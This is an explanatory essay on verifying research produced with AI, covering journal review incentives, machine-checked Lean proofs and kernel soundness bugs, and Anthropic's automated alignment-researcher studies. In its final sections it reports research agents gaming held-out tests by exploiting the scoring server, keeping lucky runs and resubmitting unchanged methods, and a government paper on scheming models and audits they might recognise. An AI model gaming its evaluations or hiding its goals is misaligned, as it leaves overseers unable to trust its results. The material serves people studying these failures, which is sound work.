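Alternatively, the editor could make the large project less attractive by having reviewers check it less deeply and small projects more deeply. This reduces imitation, but it moves reviewer time from strong research, where an extra hour would establish more, to weak research. The editor could also stop trying to tell researchers apart and treat everyone the same.

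Once results become easy enough to produce, the best combination of these responses establishes no more knowledge per hour of review than before, and often less. Reviewers then volunteer fewer hours, which adds to the loss. For example, if 10% more reviewer time would establish about 5% more knowledge, the reviewers' withdrawal makes the loss about a third larger under one simple assumption about the burden of reviewing. Achim calls this decline in verified knowledge and reviewer time a "verification bottleneck", which is a narrower use of the term than the general one. The decline can level off if the editor ends up treating everyone alike, but under some further conditions it never stops.

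The result reverses if the editor can see how good each project is. Nobody gains from imitation, so the editor can give each project the checking it merits. Making research easier to produce then only makes it easier for researchers to take part, and both verified knowledge and reviewer time rise or stay the same. The harm in Achim's model therefore comes from the editor's inability to see quality, and not from a flood of papers, since the number of researchers is fixed.

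### Evidence of strain at journals

Submissions to real journals are growing quickly. According to figures collected by Achim, the publisher Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025, up about 20% from 3.5 million the year before. Submissions to Springer Nature grew by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by only about 4–6% a year.

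Reviewers are also turning down more requests. On one major submission system, editors more than doubled their invitations over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. These changes roughly cancel out, so the number of reviews people agreed to write may not have fallen. The trend predates language models. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a finished review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

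The figures show that reviewers are under pressure, but they don't test Achim's explanation, which depends on editors losing a signal of quality. A study by Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), which Achim cites, bears on it more directly. They estimate that researchers produced between 24% and 89% more manuscripts after they began using language models, depending on the field and the researcher. More sophisticated writing was associated with a better chance of later publication in manuscripts written without language models, but with a worse chance in AI-assisted ones.

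The AI-assisted manuscripts would mislead an editor who treats good prose as a sign of good science. This is only a correlation, and publication is a rough measure of quality, but the pattern fits the idea that a signal stops working once anyone can produce it easily. Polish differs slightly from what Achim means by scope, because testing a method on more photographs adds scientific value in a way that better sentences mostly don't.

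Achim's theorems show only what follows from the assumptions, not whether any journal has reached the point where the decline begins or how large the decline would be. The main result holds checking technology fixed while production improves, but AI is improving both. Achim also notes that a decline in verified knowledge doesn't have to leave society worse off overall, since producing research costs less.

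The assumption that researchers know the quality of their own work is particularly doubtful when the work is AI-generated. Someone who posts a machine proof they can't follow may have no idea whether it is right, in which case an editor can't get them to reveal it. OpenAI presumably didn't know that three of its 722 manuscripts were faulty when it released them, since it withdrew them within a day.

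### Making checking cheaper or careless submission dearer

Submission fees could deter imitation when production costs no longer do. In the example above, a fee of at least $2,500 for the larger project would again make imitation unprofitable, provided the strong researcher still found the project worth submitting. Achim shows that, in a version of the model with two kinds of researcher and cheap enough production, such fees can restore the choices an editor would make if quality were visible. A flat fee can't do this because the weak researcher pays the same amount for either project. Yet journals that charge for submission typically charge a flat fee. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% had a submission fee, with a median of $143.

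Fees are harder on researchers with little money, and they work less well if people don't know how good their submissions are. A fee might discourage someone whose AI-generated proofs are usually wrong, but it wouldn't help that person pick out the correct ones. The organizers of the later First Proof round discouraged wrong answers without charging money. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank or openly partial answer received zero on correctness. This rewards developers for building systems that detect their own failures.

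Researchers could also pay for the reviewer time their projects use. In Achim's model, a market price for that time makes cheaper production beneficial overall, because anyone who submits a sprawling project pays for the hours it takes to check. But paying by the hour or by the report doesn't reward careful reviewing.

Better information before review would also help if researchers can't fake it, and Achim finds that it becomes more valuable as research becomes easier to produce. One of Achim's examples is evidence about research methods, which is a form of Carlsmith's process-focused evaluation. For a research agent, this evidence might be the share of its past proofs on similar problems that survived expert checking. That would give an editor some idea of how much to trust the agent's next proof, but wouldn't show whether that proof is right.

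The remaining remedy is to reduce the work of checking. Ma proposes that researchers supplement papers with "blueprints", diagrams that link each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Once a blueprint is written, readers don't have to reconstruct the argument from prose. But a research agent could produce a plausible but wrong blueprint as easily as a plausible but wrong paper, so reviewers would still have to check each link. Achim's model also supports automated checks of calculations, code and formal proofs, which would leave experts more time to judge whether a result is new and important.

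## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

Formal proof moves most of the work of checking correctness from experts to computers. This helps most when a proof is too long for anyone to referee. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. The proof consisted of about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that after years of work the journal's referees were reportedly only "99% certain" that the proof was correct and could not check all the computations.

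Hales and his collaborators eventually finished a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 work-years, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written in 11 days. Formalizing a long proof used to take far more human effort than refereeing it, but that is no longer true when an AI system writes the formal proof.

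### How a kernel certifies a theorem

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the rule that *B* can be added to the list if *A* and "*A* implies *B*" are already on it. Checking such a list requires no insight, so a computer can do it.

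Lean uses a different system for the same purpose. Every object in Lean has a type. The number 7, for example, has the type "natural number". A theorem's statement is also a type, and a proof of the theorem is an object of that type. To prove "*A* implies *B*", someone writes a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. The kernel computes the proof's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

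The statement uses terms such as "prime" or "zeta function", which need definitions. Most of these definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library with more than 700 contributors. According to Hales, it holds over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. Each definition is built from simpler ones, down to Lean's basic rules.

Nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote a proof, because Lean's kernel checks everything they submit. A stuck author could add the missing step as a new axiom, and the file would still compile. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and an extra one would be easy to spot because most mathematics needs only three standard axioms.

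Lean's kernel certifies that a particular statement follows from particular axioms and definitions. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, warns that certifying a statement this way does not establish "whether it is the intended statement".

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years promoting Lean, gives a faulty formal version of it in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In ordinary notation it reads:

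for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude 0 is false. Buzzard points out that nobody could get Lean to accept a proof of it. But a research agent asked to prove or refute the statement could return a one-line refutation, which the kernel would accept even though it has no bearing on the actual theorem.

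A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose the author notices the problem with zero and adds the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are greater than 0, but types "<" instead of ">". No natural number is less than 0, so the condition never holds and the statement is vacuously true. The kernel would accept a one-line proof, and anyone who didn't read the statement carefully would think it had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

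Someone who knows Lean would catch either mistake within seconds, but many statements are much longer. According to Buzzard, the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. A reader has to understand those lines before looking at a proof.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code never states the paper's main result. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that the main theorem had been checked would be wrong about 13% of the time.

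Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

### The Riemann hypothesis, 20 and 21 November 2026

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the conjecture matters because, if true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

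On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of its generalization to Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. He posted an archive of 175,187 Lean files with 17,374,215 lines, along with a four-page note that did not contain the proof. According to Fukui, Alpöge explained that he had found the argument with Claude, had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics, and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document. He did say that the argument started as an attempt to carry over a method that works in a neighboring part of number theory, and he credited Claude with a decisive choice in the construction.

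Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly an AI-generated one. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed this joint statement. It certifies that the proof meets these criteria:

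1. The formal statement is right. Alpöge had proved Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it without errors, and they all got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the hypothesis and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
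4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The checkers worked from an export, a file that lists the proof as plain data, so programs hidden in the Lean source could not run during the check and interfere with it.

Compiling so much code is an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An outside checker who needs the producer's hardware is not fully independent. The Riemann proof was checked more independently, because people compiled it on many different machines.

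*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) documents one of these rebuilds, on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the five final theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every module, and a second kernel, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped check an Anthropic employee's proof. But he published the scripts and logs, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT separately reached the same verdict.

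By the end of 21 November, people had very good reason to believe that the Riemann hypothesis was true, without needing a referee or a readable paper. They did need many volunteers with powerful computers, and Fukui admits that the case doesn't show whether an unknown author's files would have attracted the same help.

### Working out why it is true

On the first day, hardly anything was known about why the proof works. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

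The guide outlines the argument for human readers but leaves thirteen gaps that only the Lean code fills. On 24 November, three mathematicians proposed an open collaboration whose goals included a complete proof that people could read.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a shorter rewrite of the Lean proof that proves the same five theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, of which about 76,000 are code, and is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. Another edition, of about 300,000 lines, is meant to be easier to read.

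A rewrite could have accidentally changed the theorems, so Rubinstein checked it from scratch. The five statements matched the originals, and six kernels accepted the proof after five hours. His servers did not allow the sandbox that normally isolates the comparison tool from the code it tests, but Sutherland's runs inside the sandbox gave the same result.

Even the compact edition would fill more than 2,000 pages at 50 lines a page, and according to its release notes, quoted by Fukui, "No mathematician has read it through". Shortening the proof made it easier to check and perhaps to study, but did not by itself give anyone an idea they could use on another problem.

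### Who checks the definitions?

Apart from arguing that unreadable proofs are useless, DeMillo and Lipton object that formal proof depends on definitions that may be wrong. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. Let *V*, *E* and *F* be the numbers of corners, edges and faces. Then

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

Euler's formula for polyhedra is corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube satisfies it, with 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 4. Euler had not thought of such shapes, and mathematicians took another hundred years to work out a definition of "polyhedron" that excludes them. DeMillo and Lipton fear that an AI system that writes its own definitions will often give a flawless proof of a distorted or trivial version of a problem.

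This worry is serious, and Buzzard's first question is about it too. But DeMillo and Lipton also predict that, for truly interesting theorems, people will never finish repairing the definitions and formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". The Riemann hypothesis is about as interesting as theorems get, and every reported check of it succeeded.

One answer to the worry is to reuse statements that other people wrote before the proof existed. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the work behind Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They used the same definitions to prove Dirichlet's classical theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A definition of the zeta function that can be used to prove known results like this one is unlikely to be badly wrong.

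Even this carefully written statement could have been false because of how Lean handles undefined values. The zeta function has no value at the point 1, where it goes to infinity, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib's definition therefore produced a value there that nobody had chosen. Fukui reports that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if this value had been 0, it would have counted as a zero off the line and made the formal hypothesis false. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

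Another safeguard is to derive something from the theorem that is easier to recognize. Sutherland connected Alpöge's result to inequalities about ordinary whole numbers that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is

σ(*n*) ≤ *H* + *e*ᴴ ln *H* for every whole number *n* ≥ 1,

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and *H* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. This version doesn't mention the zeta function, so a mistake in Mathlib's definition of that function could not hide in it.

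Most AI-generated results will not have these protections. When a research agent picks its own question, it may also write the statement, the definitions and the proof. Even a famous theorem may need many new definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional cases, called sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

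A successful proof is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof should have gone through. But if a definition had let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would have become easier to prove. The proof is no evidence against that kind of error, so somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines.

The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. An AI system that translates a flawed paper into Lean may replace the flawed step with a different argument, since it only needs a proof that the kernel accepts.

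Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case and gives little indication of how often a given translator makes mistakes. Their more useful, practical warning is that a student who learns the method from the paper may be learning something false, even if the formal statement is right and the theorem holds whatever errors the paper contains.

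### Who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton's other objection is that a proof checker is human-written software, so anyone who relies on it must trust its kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. They also list the language model's reasoning, but this is a mistake because the kernel checks the finished proof however the model produced it. Users do have to trust the other components, and an error in one could let a false lemma into a shared library. People could then "prove" anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction.

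A real example of this danger came on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) Lean accepted the proof, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, and that the proof contained an invalid expression there. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues posted a fix within an hour of the bug report.

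The usual defense against such bugs is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. That failed here because the second kernel, nanoda, also accepted the false proof. The comparison tool that Lean's developers recommend for suspicious proofs did not help either, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that the two kernels shared, but according to de Moura, nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped. It had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week before the report about Lean. The false proof used both bugs at once to get through an out-of-date copy of nanoda. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. DeMillo and Lipton's explanation does fit a third kernel, lean4lean, whose author had copied the way Lean's kernel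 handles these definitions, including the bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who develops a rival proof assistant, doubted that extra kernels were worth having. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 30 July 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, suggesting that the backup is a burden and may fail too.

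Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This largely answers Paulson, although these bugs were found through a deliberate search. Nobody has yet described a case where a second kernel exposed a false proof that mathematicians had believed.

Lean's manual now groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with "malicious" ones, whose code may try to trick the user. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's kernels, regards this as a precaution (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). He has not seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug unless someone asked it to, but he reports a short spike in the number of bugs that people found with AI in Lean and other proof assistants.

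The developers' longer-term remedy is a kernel with its own proof of correctness. Claude wrote one, called con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), it comes with a formal proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from ordinary sets. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking method can therefore never accept a proof of a contradiction. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

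This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. Both compilers would now need to have bugs that let the same false proof through.

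These kernels were ready about a month before Alpöge released his proof. The Riemann result seems very unlikely to rest on a bug, because the bug would have to get past the official kernel, both verified kernels and several others. It would probably also have to survive a complete rewrite at less than a hundredth of the original length. But the margin of safety may shrink as projects grow. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running outside kernels does not scale to that size.

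Lean's logic could be flawed even if every kernel follows it perfectly. Earlier work showed that this logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after adding axioms under which certain very large infinite sets exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove that Lean's logic and this extended set theory also agree on every statement in a large class that covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lagarias's inequality can be put in this form. Someone who accepts the extended set theory therefore has no additional reason to doubt Lean's logic when it is used to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

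Most people will never examine any of this for themselves. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician who believes Lean-verified claims, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing them is "basically an appeal to authority". He is right about the typical reader, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat a Lean check, whereas a journal's readers usually can't see the referees' reports.

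### A formal proof that stopped one step short

In 2026 Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a paper about magic squares to a number theory journal. A magic square is a grid of numbers in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. Nobody knows whether a three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. Fukui claimed to prove, in about sixty pages, that it can't.

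The journal's reviewer did not look for a mistake, explaining that attempted proofs of this claim almost always contain a subtle error and that few number theorists would agree to search a long paper for it. The reviewer advised Fukui to formalize the argument in Lean with the help of AI coding agents. Fukui had never used Lean, but he spent the next few months doing this, and he counted a result as proved only if it used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

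His argument sorted the possible squares by *k*, the number of different primes that divide the entries and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Lean accepted the proof for *k* up to 2, but the step to larger values failed. The manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but Fukui needed the stronger claim that their values are never square numbers. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at *t* = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

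Fukui recognized this mistake himself while formalizing the proof in Lean. To get the code to compile without an extra axiom, he had to write the missing claim as an explicit assumption, and once he saw it on its own he realized that his manuscript contained no proof of it. A formalization can also stall because the author hasn't worked hard enough or because the library lacks a definition, so a failed attempt is only weak evidence that a theorem is false.

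The reviewer's advice shifted most of the work of verification from number theorists to Fukui, who spent months on it. He has a checked proof that his theorem follows from one clearly stated assumption, but he has not proved the theorem itself. Anyone who wants to continue can work on that assumption without reading the sixty pages.

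## Accepting a result because it works

Lean can't check the bird charity's trick for learning from mislabeled photographs, because the trick isn't a theorem, but the charity can test it. If the program makes fewer mistakes on new photographs with the trick than without it, the charity has a good reason to use the trick. This measured improvement is outcome evidence, which is a reason to trust a method whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation.

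Outcome evidence is useful for judging the work of research agents because a method that is hard to understand takes no more effort to test. For example, trying a method on a thousand photographs takes the same time whether the method is strange or familiar. But the measurement has to reflect what people care about, and the effect has to last when conditions change. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which research agents worked on AI safety problems that had numerical scores, and both requirements were hard to meet.

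### Nine agents and one number

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports on nine research agents working on a well-known problem. People may one day have to train AI models more capable than themselves, and some of their feedback will be wrong. Researchers study this situation on a small scale, with a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is for the strong model to become much better than the weak one.

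In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion, so both were small by current standards.

Wen and colleagues scored each method by its "performance gap recovered", or PGR. The gap is the difference between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy that the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels:

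PGR = (accuracy with the method − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75. A method that leaves the strong model no better than the teacher has a PGR of 0.

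Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start. The agents shared findings on a forum, and a remote server scored their attempts. Their best method reached 0.97. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

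This comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, and if they worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on it, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also had the researchers' code to start from. Still, the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is very large, and 0.97 leaves almost no room for improvement on that dataset.

The researchers could still follow what the agents had done. One method, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, partly by comparing the label with the strong model's own prediction. It then trained the strong model on corrected labels. Wen and colleagues write that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing them would have. They expect that agents optimized only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

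### Moving a method to a new setting

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on new subjects, where the model judged whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code was correct. They could adjust each method's settings but not add or remove parts. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

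Wen and colleagues attribute the failure on code to the second method's heavy reliance on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much worse for code than for mathematics. Someone who knew how the method worked could have predicted this problem, but someone who knew only its high scores on chat and mathematics would have had no reason to expect it.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, small enough to be noise. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method that scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tried on that system. The trial was also crude, because the researchers drew on the model's knowledge only through one-letter answers. It provides little evidence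 about the agents' other methods, but it is a good reason not to adopt a method for a large model just because it scored well on small ones.

### What gaming does to a held-out test

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignore the teacher. Others exploited the scoring server or kept the luckiest of many random runs. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the test. The researchers had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating, but none of them had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after they patched the old ones.

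A held-out test is supposed to use data that the agent never saw while developing its method. The agents never saw the correct labels for the chat test, but they could submit as many attempts as they liked and see each score. An agent that keeps whatever raises its score gradually fits its method to the test, even if it isn't trying to cheat. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had essentially become a validation set, the data that developers use to choose between versions of a method. Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

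New test questions don't always solve this. For each subject, the researchers had set aside questions that were harder than the training questions or came from other sources, but the agents' shortcuts on mathematics and code worked on those too, presumably because both sets had the same patterns. A good held-out test has to differ from the development data in ways that would break a shortcut, and the agent shouldn't learn how it scored. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets. By that standard, 0.94 and 0.47 are better evidence about the best method than 0.97.

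### Ten failures that already have tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a follow-up with more safeguards. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small open model. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor.

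The score for each failure came from three to five public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which drops more than an ordinary average when a method makes little progress on one benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no progress on one of them, the geometric mean is zero.

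The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark for each failure was hidden from them entirely. For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. Some hidden benchmarks were much more demanding than others. The blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the one for prompt injection (instructions smuggled into text that a model is processing) tested the model in a new setting, where it uses software tools. The one for power-seeking only used other games from a benchmark that the agents had already been optimizing for.

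Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test that had played no part in the choice. They used Petri, in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and an AI judge scores the worst behavior in the conversation. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though these were still small compared with commercial models.

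Two extra runs suggest that the audits were worth doing, because the benchmark scores alone could not have shown which methods to prefer. In these runs, the agents could use a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the scores the agents were optimizing. In the audits, the novel method for power-seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

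Outcome evidence can also miss harm that nobody measures carefully. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But each of these tests had only 200 or 300 questions, so a model's score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before they rejected the method. Instruction-following got worse under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, though each drop was within the margin of error. If the methods had made no difference, ten drops would be about as likely as ten tails in a row, or 1 in 1,024. Some runs started from the same model, which makes ten drops somewhat more likely by chance, but chance is still a poor explanation. Chen and colleagues admit that the check can rule out a collapse but can't establish that a model's abilities are unchanged.

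Cheating seems to have been rarer than the April study might suggest, though the researchers may just have caught less of it. An AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to mention it in their written reasoning, though future models might not.

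### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. On deception, they closed 85% on average, while proposals from six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Twenty-eight researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. All had published on at least one of the ten, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the check on general abilities.

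But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they scored, whereas the agents spent most of their time doing this. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. Another of their experiments suggests that the opportunity to revise mattered more than the quality of the first idea. They started 30 new runs from the human proposals, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the humans might have done much better with a few rounds of feedback. It doesn't show that their ideas were as good as the agents' final methods, because the agents could abandon a human idea that wasn't working.

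The last experiment came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, before most of that model's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on audits covering the ten failures. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. The early version's score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the audit score, so the audits were no longer an independent test. Nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

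### When nobody can safely observe the outcome

All ten failures have benchmarks because people already know how to provoke and recognize them. Developers most need to know whether a more capable model would do something catastrophic if it had the chance, and they can't safely test that by giving it the chance.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, considers a plan for automated alignment research in which each generation of research agents gathers the evidence that the next generation is safe. The final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The paper argues that even if the current agents are honest and don't sabotage the work, they could produce a convincing assessment that is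 badly wrong.

Because researchers can't observe the outcome they care about, they measure proxies for it. They might test whether the model answers questions honestly, look for signs of deception in its internals, or try a training technique on a weaker and safer model. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about how the new model will behave with real power. This is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment on it is systematically flawed. Petri's audits are also proxies, since a model that recognizes an audit could behave well in it and badly elsewhere.

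Scientists often make mistakes, but in most fields they eventually find out. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave the idea up after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity, and their decades of error did little damage. But a developer that wrongly judges a powerful model safe may release it, and could discover the mistake too late to correct it.

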